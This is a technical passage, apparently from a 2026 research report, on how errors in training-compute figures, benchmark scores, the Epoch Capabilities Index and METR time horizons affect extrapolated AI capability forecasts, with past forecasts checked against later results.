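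The later stages of training can raise scores much more than their share of compute suggests. OpenAI's o1 was probably GPT-4o with extra reasoning training, which Epoch AI thinks used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. The score on a set of difficult science questions rose from 48% to 77%, while log compute rose by at most 0.04. No plausible slope for pretraining compute would predict a 29-point gain from that increase, although o1 also generated longer reasoning before each answer.

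The missing amount may also grow over time. According to Epoch AI, compute for reasoning training had been growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. Once the two are equal, a figure that covers only pretraining is half the true total, which makes it too low by 0.30 in log10 units. According to backslashN, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed that the company's ceiling includes reinforcement learning, so it avoids this problem.

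Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", creates a larger ambiguity because a database may or may not count the teacher's compute. DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. Including BERT's compute makes DistilBERT's figure 34 times higher, a difference of 1.5 on the log scale, which is as large as the 90% range for a Speculative record. When one teacher has several students, it is not obvious how to count the teacher's compute. Meta used its largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, to train the two smaller ones, and counting Behemoth's compute in full for both would give their figures a large shared component.

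Synthetic data, which one model generates to train another, usually matters less. Generating it for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining, so including it would add about 0.1 to the base-10 logarithm of the compute figure. Epoch AI leaves this compute out of its totals, but the EU AI Act includes it. Totals usually also omit the compute for training reward models, which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

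Number formats add another inconsistency. Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one, though the longer format is more precise. Two developers who use the same chips for the same time can therefore record very different totals if they use different formats.

Definitions of which compute to count are still unsettled. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a classification for rules that would limit the compute companies use to improve AI. They would rather count too much than too little, which makes sense for a limit but could add irrelevant compute to a forecast's inputs. A forecaster needs to use the same definition for every model in the data and for the future model.

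### Missing figures for closed models

For some recent models, the public evidence doesn't establish the order of magnitude of training compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that some people thought xAI had completed a training run of 10^27 FLOP, a figure the article calls dubious, while others put it closer to 10^26.

Filling gaps in compute records by extending past trends is risky. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* concludes that GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor because OpenAI had put more effort into later-stage training. It adds that compute for the best models had grown more slowly than people might have expected a year earlier. An analyst who assumed steady growth would have overestimated compute for several of the newest models at once.

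Leaving those models out avoids the bad figures but makes the extrapolation longer. In the eight-model example, the standard deviation of the trend at 10^28 FLOP was 3.8 points with errors of 0.3. Without the two newest models, it rises to 6.6 points. Including them with Speculative errors of 0.91 reduces it only to 5.8 points, assuming independent errors and the correct weights.

### Algorithmic progress

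Even an exact compute figure can mislead a forecaster, because better methods get more capability from the same number of operations. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. A model trained a year later with the same compute therefore performs as though it had used six times as much, an increase of 0.78 on the log10 scale. If scores rise 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, the later model scores 7.8 points higher.

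Forecasters can allow for this by replacing log compute x with effective compute,

$$x_{\text{eff}} = x + a\,(t-t_0),$$

where t is the date of training in years, t₀ is a reference date and a is 0.78. If they use x alone, the missing term acts like an input error, but it behaves differently from the classical kind. Newer models usually have more compute, so the missing term grows with x and makes the fitted slope too steep.

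Suppose log compute rises by g a year along the trend. The slope against raw compute is then

$$\beta\left(1+\frac{a}{g}\right).$$

If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, g is 0.65 and a true slope of 10 becomes 22. The forecast is right on average for a future model if compute and efficiency keep growing at their past rates. For a model trained today with ten times the usual compute, the forecast is 12 points too high, because the slope includes improvements that come from better methods.

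The adjustment depends on an uncertain rate. If a has a standard deviation of τ, the errors in effective compute for models i and j have covariance

$$C_{ij} = \tau^2\,(t_i-t_0)(t_j-t_0).$$

This can go into the correction matrix for shared errors. With a made-up τ of 0.15, the 90% range for annual progress is 3.4-fold to 10.6-fold. The error is 0.30 for a model two years from the reference date and 0.60 for one four years away. The future model has this kind of error too, even if the forecaster specifies its raw compute exactly.

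A single annual rate of efficiency improvement may not describe every model. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help large training runs more than small ones. In his made-up example, one method improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25 FLOP. Applying the same adjustment to models trained at those two scales would misplace at least one of them on the compute axis.

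The rate may also have changed recently. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's published losses on a fixed set of its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Larger training runs may account for some of the acceleration, so it doesn't directly measure efficiency. According to 机器之心, the ECI did not speed up by a similar factor, so it is hard to convert the faster fall in loss into a new value of *a*.

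Kaplan thinks efficiency could eventually improve fast enough for a developer to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any one training run, even with no limit on the pace of its research. Scores would then keep rising while recorded compute stayed about the same, and a curve fitted to compute alone could not predict the next model's score.

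## Records: how large the errors in benchmark scores are

A benchmark score is usually within a few percentage points of what a repeat test would give, but near the top of the scale a few points can correspond to a large difference in capability. Indices that combine many benchmarks average out some of the errors, but not the ones that affect many models at once.

### Sampling error

A benchmark's questions are a sample of those its designers could have asked. If a model would answer a share p of that larger pool correctly, its score on n independent questions has a standard deviation of

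$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a model that scores 80% on 100 questions, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 72% to 88%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

Questions are often not independent. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues point out in *HiBayES* that advanced evaluations often have a nested structure. If the 100 questions come in 20 groups of five, and a model's results within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times what it would be for independent questions, and the standard deviation rises to 5.9 points.

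Scores on the same benchmark share part of this error. If the questions happen to be easier than the pool they represent, every model's score is too high. Comparisons between models are therefore more reliable than the scores themselves.

### Checkpoints and test conditions

Scores also vary when the questions stay the same. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured this with checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. Over the last 30 checkpoints of models with one billion parameters, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, spanned 1.7 percentage points. If those scores were independent Gaussian draws, their standard deviation was about 0.4 points. For comparison, a benchmark of 1,000 independent questions has a sampling error of 1.6 points for a model that gets half of them right.

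The researchers also trained 20 models of that size, ten with different random starting values and ten with the training data in different orders. The noise from both sources correlated closely with the noise between late checkpoints (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). A developer can therefore use the late checkpoints of a single run to estimate how much a score depends on chance in training, instead of paying for several runs.

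This noise limits how accurate a forecast can appear. Heineman and colleagues used small models to predict how a model with 13 billion parameters would score on 30 tasks. Their errors tended to be larger on tasks where the large model's scores varied more between its late checkpoints. The correlation was 0.653, so noise accounted for about 43% of the variation in error between tasks. If a forecast is closer to the final score than the late checkpoints' scores are to each other, some of its accuracy is luck.

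These figures come from models with at most 32 billion parameters, whose checkpoints were available. Outside testers usually have only the released version of a commercial model, so they can't average over its checkpoints.

Prompts, tools and token budgets can matter more. For example, no model finished AISI's hacking exercise on a small token budget. In January 2026 METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, enlarged its set of tasks, moved to different testing software and recalculated the time horizons of 14 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the new estimates generally lay within the old confidence intervals. This result is more reassuring, but the old intervals were wide, and METR changed the tasks and the software together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

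Developers can also choose favourable test conditions or report only their best results. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running its own tests and collecting scores from independent leaderboards. It also warns that developers can optimise models for particular benchmarks, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. Such optimisation would raise the scores of all of a developer's models, much as a wrong assumption about a developer's hardware shifts all of that developer's compute figures.

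### How the ECI combines scores

The ECI uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Two models that took different benchmarks are comparable if other models took both sets. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model m on benchmark b as

$$\mu_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}},$$

where C_m is the model's capability (its ECI), D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two of the benchmarks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI, so a score on ARC-AGI locates a model more precisely if the model is in the right range.

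On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI published a Bayesian version of the index. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry and Emilia Álvarez (2026) say that it gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and lets users compare models directly. The software estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, along with a noise level σ_b for each benchmark, and produces thousands of plausible sets of values. A model's ECI is the average over these sets, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. A forecaster can therefore get a standard deviation by dividing the interval's half-width by 1.645 instead of 1.96.

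In this model, the standard deviation of a score is

$$2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)},$$

which is largest at 50% and shrinks towards both ends of the scale. The slope of the curve, αμ(1 − μ), shrinks faster. Dividing the first by the second is the delta method in reverse, and gives the uncertainty in capability from a single score:

$$\operatorname{SD}(C) \approx \frac{2\sigma_b}{\alpha_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}}.$$

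Epoch AI's prior for the noise level of a typical benchmark is centred on 0.1. With that noise level and ARC-AGI's slope, the standard deviation is 1.9 ECI points for a score of 50%, 4.4 for 95% and 9.6 for 99%. Four independent scores of 50% on benchmarks like this would reduce the standard deviation to 1.0. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90% after normalization, which excludes the worst cases.

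Normalization corrects scores for guessing. Ho and colleagues note that random answers to four-option questions score 25%. Rescaling so that 25% becomes zero and 100% stays the same turns a raw score of 85% into 80% and makes any error in the score a third larger.

Gemini 3 Pro's interval, which probably comes from Epoch AI's older method, extends 2.4 points below the estimate and 4.4 above. Saturation makes the upper side longer because high scores are stronger evidence against low capability than against very high capability. A Gaussian with the same width would therefore understate the chance that the model is much better than its estimate.

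*A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on LessWrong, makes a similar calculation with a simplified version of the index. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath puts a model at 161.6 ± 0.75, and a score of 95% puts it at 176 ± 4. The error grows more than fivefold because the post assumes the same noise at every score. With Epoch AI's noise formula, it would grow by a factor of only 2.3. Sampling error shrinks near the ceiling, as in Epoch AI's formula, but some other errors don't.

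### Faulty questions and perfect scores

Faulty questions can make models look less capable than they are, especially models near the top of a benchmark. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 5% of questions, and models get no credit for correct answers to them. A model that would score 50% on a sound benchmark scores 47.5%, and one that would score 97% scores 92%. On the curve relating ARC-AGI scores to ECI, these losses make the first model look 0.5 ECI points less capable and the second 4.8 points. Fitting the curve to the faulty scores would remove only part of the error, because the curve rises to 100% while the benchmark's real ceiling is 95%. In October 2026, Epoch AI announced an initiative to audit benchmarks (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

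Perfect scores cause a different problem, because Epoch AI describes the scatter of scores with a beta distribution, which only covers values strictly between 0 and 1. The software therefore changes any score above 99.9% to 99.9%, and any below 0.1% to 0.1%. In *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (17 November 2026), Tim H pointed out that this choice affects the index.

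This happens because the fit treats the clipped value as an exact measurement. The table shows how large the effect could be in a made-up case with one benchmark that has ARC-AGI's slope and a noise level of 0.1. It gives the capability that makes a perfect score most probable after clipping.

| Value that replaces 100% | Most likely capability, relative to the benchmark's difficulty |
|---|---|
| 99% | 17.3 points above |
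| 99.9% | 21.1 points above |
| 99.99% | 23.4 points above |

The same perfect result can therefore change a model's estimated capability by six points, depending on a setting unrelated to the model. Clipping also puts a soft upper limit on estimated capability. The fit treats a clipped score of 99.9% as evidence against very high capability, because a much stronger model should score closer to 100%. But a perfect score shows only that the model is at least good enough to get everything right. Epoch AI could instead use the probability of scoring 99.9% or more, which keeps rising with capability.

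In the real index, a model's other scores limit the shift. But the clipped value also affects the benchmark's estimated slope and noise, so it can change the ECI of models that never had a perfect score.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon avoids the arbitrary units of an index by measuring capability in human working time. METR gives each model a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

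$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta_j\log_2 t.$$

Here p_j(t) is the chance that model j succeeds at a task that takes a person time t. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which this chance is one half, which is t = 2^(α_j/β_j).

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of the interval is more than 12 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings higher. If the frontier time horizon doubles every four months, the interval covers nearly 15 months of progress. Like the interval for Gemini 3 Pro, it is lopsided, extending 1.2 doublings below the estimate and 2.5 above.

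Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the width partly to a shortage of difficult tasks. Only 19 tasks were estimated to take humans more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 19 independent tasks, the standard error of its success rate is about 11 percentage points. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most tasks behind the original estimates took human contractors eight hours or less, so time horizons above eight hours rely heavily on the fitted curve.

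The human times have errors too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains that METR usually had about four people attempt each task and took the geometric mean of the successful times. For the 29% of tasks with too few valid results, METR used an expert's estimate instead. Cotra adds that such estimates are more common for the long tasks, which matter most for new models.

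In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through to the time horizons, whose confidence intervals widened by only 14%, presumably because errors in separate tasks partly cancel out. A systematic error had a larger effect. When the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, the time horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28–47%.

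Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every time horizon by the same factor shifts the trend on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope, as does an error shared by all the compute figures. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have used more skilled people for harder tasks, a bias that could change the slope but can't be tested with the available data. More skilled people finish sooner, so the recorded times for long tasks would be too short, and the time horizons of the newest models would be too low.

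Nguyen and Fithian questioned the shape of the curve instead. They reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, replacing log human time with a flexible function of it shared by all the AI models. Their second statistical model also gives each task its own hidden difficulty, and allows results to be correlated within families of similar tasks and between repeated attempts at the same task. Correlated attempts provide less information, so if the correlation were 0.5, six attempts would provide about as much as 1.7 independent ones.

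They found that task difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises roughly linearly with log time elsewhere. A model whose time horizon goes from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both have improved tenfold on METR's scale. Their estimates also predicted held-out results better than the baseline they took from METR's work. They don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

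In the flat stretch, difficulty barely changes with task length, so a small error in a model's measured success rate also causes a large error in its time horizon. If the curve is a fifth as steep there as elsewhere, the same error in capability makes the time horizon wrong by five times as many doublings. GPT-4's time horizon of about 4 minutes falls within this stretch, so time horizons can be imprecise in the middle of the historical data as well as at its upper end.

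The choice of statistical model increasingly affects time horizon estimates as fewer tasks remain above the horizon. Barry, who worked on this problem for METR before managing the ECI, notes the growing effect in *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost*. Any reasonable curve would cross 50% at nearly the same place if there were plenty of tasks on both sides of the time horizon, but when most of the tasks are on one side, the crossing point depends on how the curve continues where tasks are scarce.

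METR tried to fill the gap in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities they track are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which also gives the four-month doubling time, says the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The longer tasks allow METR to measure longer time horizons, but it had to estimate how long they would take humans.

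Scores on open-ended tasks have other errors. In one such task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who judged the designs found none of them useful. When every model scores zero, the scores don't show which is closest to succeeding, and the same problem arises in finding the leader when every model scores 100%. Human judges can also disagree, whereas a program that checks code usually gives the same result each time.

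### Using a score as the input to a second fit

Errors in a benchmark score or index value used as an input affect the fit in the same way as errors in compute, but their size varies by model. They tend to be largest for the newest models, because few benchmarks are still hard enough to measure them. These models also have the most influence on an extrapolation.

Suppose a forecaster uses the ECI to predict the time horizon of a future model. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 ECI points roughly corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon, so the slope is 0.2 doublings per point. Eight made-up models have recorded ECI values from 135 to 170 in steps of 5, and their time horizons have a noise of 0.4 doublings. The forecaster predicts the trend at an ECI of exactly 185.

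The table assumes Berkson errors, which don't flatten the slope. The corrected interval uses the right error variance for each model but assumes the errors are independent.

| Errors in the ECI values (standard deviation) | Coverage, standard interval | Coverage, corrected interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% |
| 1 point for every model | 92% | 95% |
| 1 point for the six oldest, 4 points for the two newest | 70% | 95% |
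| The same, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two newest | 63% | 93% |

Errors of one point hardly matter here, but larger errors in two of the eight values make the standard interval far too narrow. The correction works well because it cuts the newest model's weight in the forecast from 0.67 to 0.34. Using a single average error variance for all eight models would leave the weights unchanged.

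ECI errors are probably closer to classical than to Berkson. Epoch AI gives each model's capability a wide, flat prior, which doesn't pull unusually high estimates towards the average. The errors would therefore flatten the slope. If true ECI values are spread evenly over 35 points and the errors have a standard deviation of 2, the attenuation factor is 0.96. For frontier models spread over only 10 points, it is 0.68.

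The errors are correlated because models share benchmarks. Suppose only three benchmarks still separate the newest models, each with equal influence on their ECI, and the fit overestimates the difficulty of one by 3 points. All of the newest models then appear 1 point too capable. The estimates for older models hardly change, because those models have informative scores on a dozen other benchmarks. Since the shared error mostly affects the newest models, it makes the estimated trend too steep.

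The two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, introduce a more general shared error. Neither has an interval, and any error in the distance between them stretches or shrinks the whole scale. If the fit puts GPT-5 one point too far above Claude 3.5 Sonnet before rescaling, every distance from 130 shrinks by a factor of 20/21. A model that belongs at 140 would appear at 139.5. One that belongs at 174, the score that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report for Claude Fable 5.2 in *The Epoch Brief*, would appear at 171.9.

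On a straight line, this error cancels out if the forecast input is on the same scale as the data, but not if the forecaster mixes values from different versions of the index. Epoch AI refits all the models together when it adds data, so a model's ECI can change even if nobody has retested it. A forecaster should take every value from the same version.

Each published interval describes only one model, so the intervals don't include these correlations. But the Bayesian software produces sets of plausible capabilities that each cover all the models, and Epoch AI's code is public. A forecaster can therefore calculate the covariance between any two models' capabilities across those sets and use it in the correction for shared errors.

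These covariances still depend on the assumption that one number can describe a model's capability. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), an outside reconstruction, instead separates fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and performance on older question-answering tests. Four of its ten runs settled on a second solution that placed the human comparison groups slightly differently, which was enough to move the dates at which AI would overtake them by months or years. An interval from a single run that stayed near one solution would not have included this uncertainty.

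With a single index, a model's score also depends on which benchmarks are used to test it. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that performs at the level of an ECI of 160 on mathematics but has a general ECI of 155. If testers had run only mathematics benchmarks, they would have estimated its general ECI about 5 points too high. Adding more mathematics benchmarks would have narrowed the interval without correcting the error.

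When a forecaster uses the ECI to predict a benchmark that is part of the index, the errors in the input and output are positively correlated, because a lucky result on that benchmark raises both. This correlation can offset the flattening of the fitted slope or even make the slope too steep, and it makes the points lie closer to the line than they should. Recalculating the index without that benchmark removes the overlap but widens the interval for any model with few other informative scores.

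## Extrapolated forecasts checked against later results

Extrapolations of AI performance have often missed by more than errors in compute figures could explain. Forecasts from studies with exact compute figures were still wrong when the scores were noisy or the fitted curve had the wrong shape. Forecasts based on release dates, which have almost no input error, were too low when progress sped up in 2024.

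### Forecasts with exact compute figures

Researchers who train their own models know how much compute they used, so their forecast errors must have causes other than mismeasured compute. Schram and colleagues had training runs from 30 small language models, with the loss recorded at 11 points in each. They fitted a GP to some of the runs, used it to predict the rest, and derived a scaling law from the real and predicted runs together. The law fitted to all 30 real runs had a slope of −0.056.

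| Share of total compute in the runs used to fit the GP | Predicted slope | Spread over ten repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | −0.043 | 0.002 |
| 34% | −0.052 | 0.005 |
| 85% | −0.059 | 0.006 |

The slope estimated from the lowest-compute set of runs was 23% too flat. Classical errors of 0.3 in compute would flatten a slope by about as much over the same range, 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP, so a flat slope alone isn't evidence of bad compute figures. Extrapolating the flatter law to 10^23 FLOP gives a loss roughly 15% too high. The ten repeats hardly differed, which shows that the method was stable but not that it was accurate.

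The GP's intervals were probably too narrow as well. Schram and colleagues scored its forecasts by negative log predictive density, for which lower is better. With the set that took the least compute, the average squared error in the loss was 0.03. A Gaussian forecast with errors of that size and a constant width matched to them would have scored about −0.3. The GP scored 2.6, although its score varied widely between repeats.

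A benchmark can be harder to extrapolate than loss because small models may all score close to zero. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) predicted the score of a model trained with 10^23 FLOP on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model scored 25.9%. A standard S-curve fitted to models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10^22 FLOP only reduced the error to 12 points. Models below 10^22 FLOP scored between 0.5% and 2%, which gave little indication of where the steep part of the curve would begin.

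The researchers got round this by giving the models hints. In the most accurate version, a stronger model that had the solution influenced each word of the answer. With C for log compute and H for the strength of the hint, they fitted

$$\text{accuracy} = \max\{F,\; L+(A-L)\,S(\beta_1 C+\beta_2 H+\beta_3)\},$$

where S is the logistic curve, F and L set the lower end and A is the ceiling. Hints lift the small models' scores off the floor, so the forecaster can estimate the effect of compute from them and then set H to zero. This reduced the miss to less than 3 points, over a thousandfold increase in compute.

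Noise in the outputs still mattered. Over nine training sets, the average error was 10.2 points when van Adrichem and colleagues used one training run at each level of compute, and 3.3 points when they averaged the scores of all available runs, usually three. Averaging three runs should reduce independent noise by a factor of only 1.7, so the rest of the improvement probably came from chance or from the curve's sensitivity to small changes in the data.

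In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to improve forecast intervals by training a neural network on 1.6 million artificial scaling curves. Given the first part of a real curve, the network predicts a distribution for the rest. They tested it on more than 300 curves from image and language models, most of which plotted performance against the amount of training data. The network's typical errors were about 2–3%. A GP whose kernel included a neural network had errors 3.5 to 7 times as large and sometimes predicted impossible negative values.

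Even the better method may have had poor coverage. Lee and colleagues measured the average squared gap between the nominal and actual coverage of its intervals, which ranged from 0.05 to 0.11 across four groups of curves. If they pooled the curves in each group, the typical gap was 23 to 34 percentage points. If they measured each curve separately, the result is less worrying, because intervals often miss many points on the same curve together. In the extreme case where they contain either all of a curve's points or none, perfectly calibrated intervals would have an average squared gap of 0.17.

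The artificial curves could bend several times, but a curve that was improving at the last observed point never had a new bend after it. Lee and colleagues considered such bends too hard to predict and thought that allowing for them would make the intervals too wide. The network's intervals therefore rest on the assumption that an improving trend will continue in the same form.

The forecasts in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the right coverage, with 80% intervals that contained 77.6% of the results, but they extrapolated only a short distance. A neural network used the first 20% of a training run to predict accuracy on 66 tasks for the rest of the run, at most a fivefold increase in compute. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves, even though the researchers gave those curves the true loss from the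 rest of the run.

The forecasting models had learned from 9,504 earlier accuracy curves, far more than anyone has for frontier models. The logistic curves did about four times worse on unfamiliar model families than on repeat runs of familiar ones. Exact compute figures didn't improve the results on unfamiliar families, because the relationship between loss and accuracy had changed.

### Forecasts by release date

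Many public forecasts extrapolate from release dates instead of compute. Dates are known almost exactly, so these forecasts show how large the errors can be without input noise.

Ho and colleagues extended the trend in their capability estimate from September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated capability over the following year. They chose that date because it came just before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When they fitted a line with one bend to the whole series, the bend came in April 2024, where the rate of progress rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year.

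Forecasts can miss by much more when the history is shorter. In Epoch AI's data, for example, five models set successive ECI records from March 2023 to June 2024, starting with GPT-4 at 126.2 and ending with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. A straight line fitted to their scores by release date predicts 131 for August 2025, with a 95% interval for a new score from about 124 to 138. GPT-5 came out that month and scored 150. The interval accounts for uncertainty about the slope and scatter around the line, but it assumes a constant rate of progress.

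A curve that bends upwards might have done better, but choosing one is difficult. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data from each of four capability measures and compared their predictions with later results. It repeated the test as each observation was added, mainly judging forecasts for the next six months. On three of the measures, including the ECI and METR's time horizon, the best choice was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line rising two to three times as fast.

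Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a precise growth rate. On the fourth measure, based on the benchmark WeirdML, a single straight line did best. A forecaster in the summer of 2024 also couldn't have fitted the pair of lines, because there were no reasoning models yet.

Noise can also make a steady trend look like an accelerating one. Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data without any acceleration, and it wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average. The observed increase in the ECI's growth rate is less likely to be a false alarm because growth in METR's time horizon sped up in the same year. But the size of the change is uncertain, as Epoch AI estimated that the growth rate rose by 90% for the ECI and 40% for the time horizon.

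### Time horizons plotted against compute

The LessWrong post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* is a rare public extrapolation with measurement error on both axes. It plots METR's time horizons against Epoch AI's compute estimates, both on logarithmic scales. The fitted slope was 0.694 (R² = 0.73), so ten times as much compute went with a time horizon about five times as long. When the fit used only four GPT models, the slope fell to 0.509, so the same increase went with a time horizon about 3.2 times as long.

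Errors in the compute figures could explain some or all of the scatter around this line. If they were classical errors and the only source of scatter, the attenuation factor would equal the R², and the true slope would be 0.694/0.73 = 0.95. If the recorded figures were spread evenly over four orders of magnitude, the errors would need a standard deviation of 0.6 orders of magnitude to explain all the scatter, which is about what Epoch AI's Likely grade implies. Errors of 0.3, as for the Confident grade, would explain only a quarter of the scatter and make the slope about 7% too flat.

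Ignoring improvements in training methods has a larger effect in the opposite direction, making the slope about 2.2 times too steep at the growth rates assumed earlier. The author acknowledged this problem and noted that Qwen2 72B had a much longer time horizon than GPT-3.5 despite using roughly the same compute. Time horizons also correlated more closely with release date than with compute.

Later results were far above the extrapolated line of time horizon against training compute. The line gives a time horizon of 2.5 months at 10^31 FLOP, which implies that a 12-hour time horizon needs about 7 × 10^27 FLOP. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. Anthropic hasn't published the model's training compute, but the line predicts only about 40 minutes at 10^26 FLOP, the company's ceiling for most of its 2026 models, and about 80 minutes at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, Nesov's original guess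 for the Opus 4 models.

Noise in the time horizon doesn't explain the gap either, because even the low end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 hours. Part of the explanation is that the dataset had no compute figures for several reasoning models, including o1 and o3. A commenter on the post pointed out that two models trained to reason with reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were already above a line drawn through the earlier GPT models.

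### Forecasts for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon METR measured by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% interval from 15 to 40 hours. The longest measured at that time was about five hours. Cotra started from a doubling time of slightly more than six months, which implied a little under 20 hours, and raised the forecast because growth might have sped up. On 5 March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra expected more than 100 hours.

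If the January forecast was Gaussian on a logarithmic scale, its standard deviation was about 0.84 doublings. A time horizon of 100 hours was 2.1 doublings above the 24-hour median, so the probability of reaching it was only about 1%. Getting from five hours to 24 by the end of the year required a doubling about every six months, while reaching 100 hours required one about every three months. Both forecasts used release dates, so errors in compute figures did not affect the revision.

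Errors in the measured time horizons mattered. The forecast started from Claude Opus 4.5, and in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* the upper end of that model's interval was 2.3 times the estimate. That is a difference of 1.2 doublings, more than the distance from Cotra's median to the top of the 60% interval. The result for Opus 4.6 was also compatible with the old trend. At a doubling every six months, the time horizon would have reached 6.7 hours in the two and a half months between the two models, which is inside METR's interval for Opus 4.6. Cotra didn't take the 12-hour figure literally and relied partly on how many long tasks the model had solved.

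Later evidence suggests that Cotra's January forecast was too low. With the four-month doubling time that Newsroom America reported in November, the time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 50 hours starting from Opus 4.5's estimate, or 80 hours starting from Opus 4.6's. Both figures are above the January forecast's interval and below the March forecast.

Other forecasters also came to expect faster progress. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one author's median date for AI that could replace a company's human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, after only three months. The reasons included new models and a switch to METR's revised time horizons. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* revised an earlier forecast that progress would be slower in 2026 than in 2025, and now predicted that it would be faster. The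 time horizon on large software tasks that are easy to check seemed to be about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, rather than four times as long, as expected.

According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR's analysis software mistakenly included a penalty term until early March 2026 and so didn't find the best-fitting curve for each model. Forecasters who used the old estimates had data with a systematic error, and their forecasts' later scores might depend on which version of the time horizon they had meant to predict.

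Forecasts of individual benchmarks have had a more mixed record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the median predictions of 421 people with the best scores at the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
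| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |

Half of the forecast error on OSWorld appeared only after publication, when Epoch AI raised the result from 66.3% to 72.6%. On Cybench, some forecasters wrongly assumed that companies would be reluctant to report high scores, which is an error about developers' reporting rather than the speed of model improvement.

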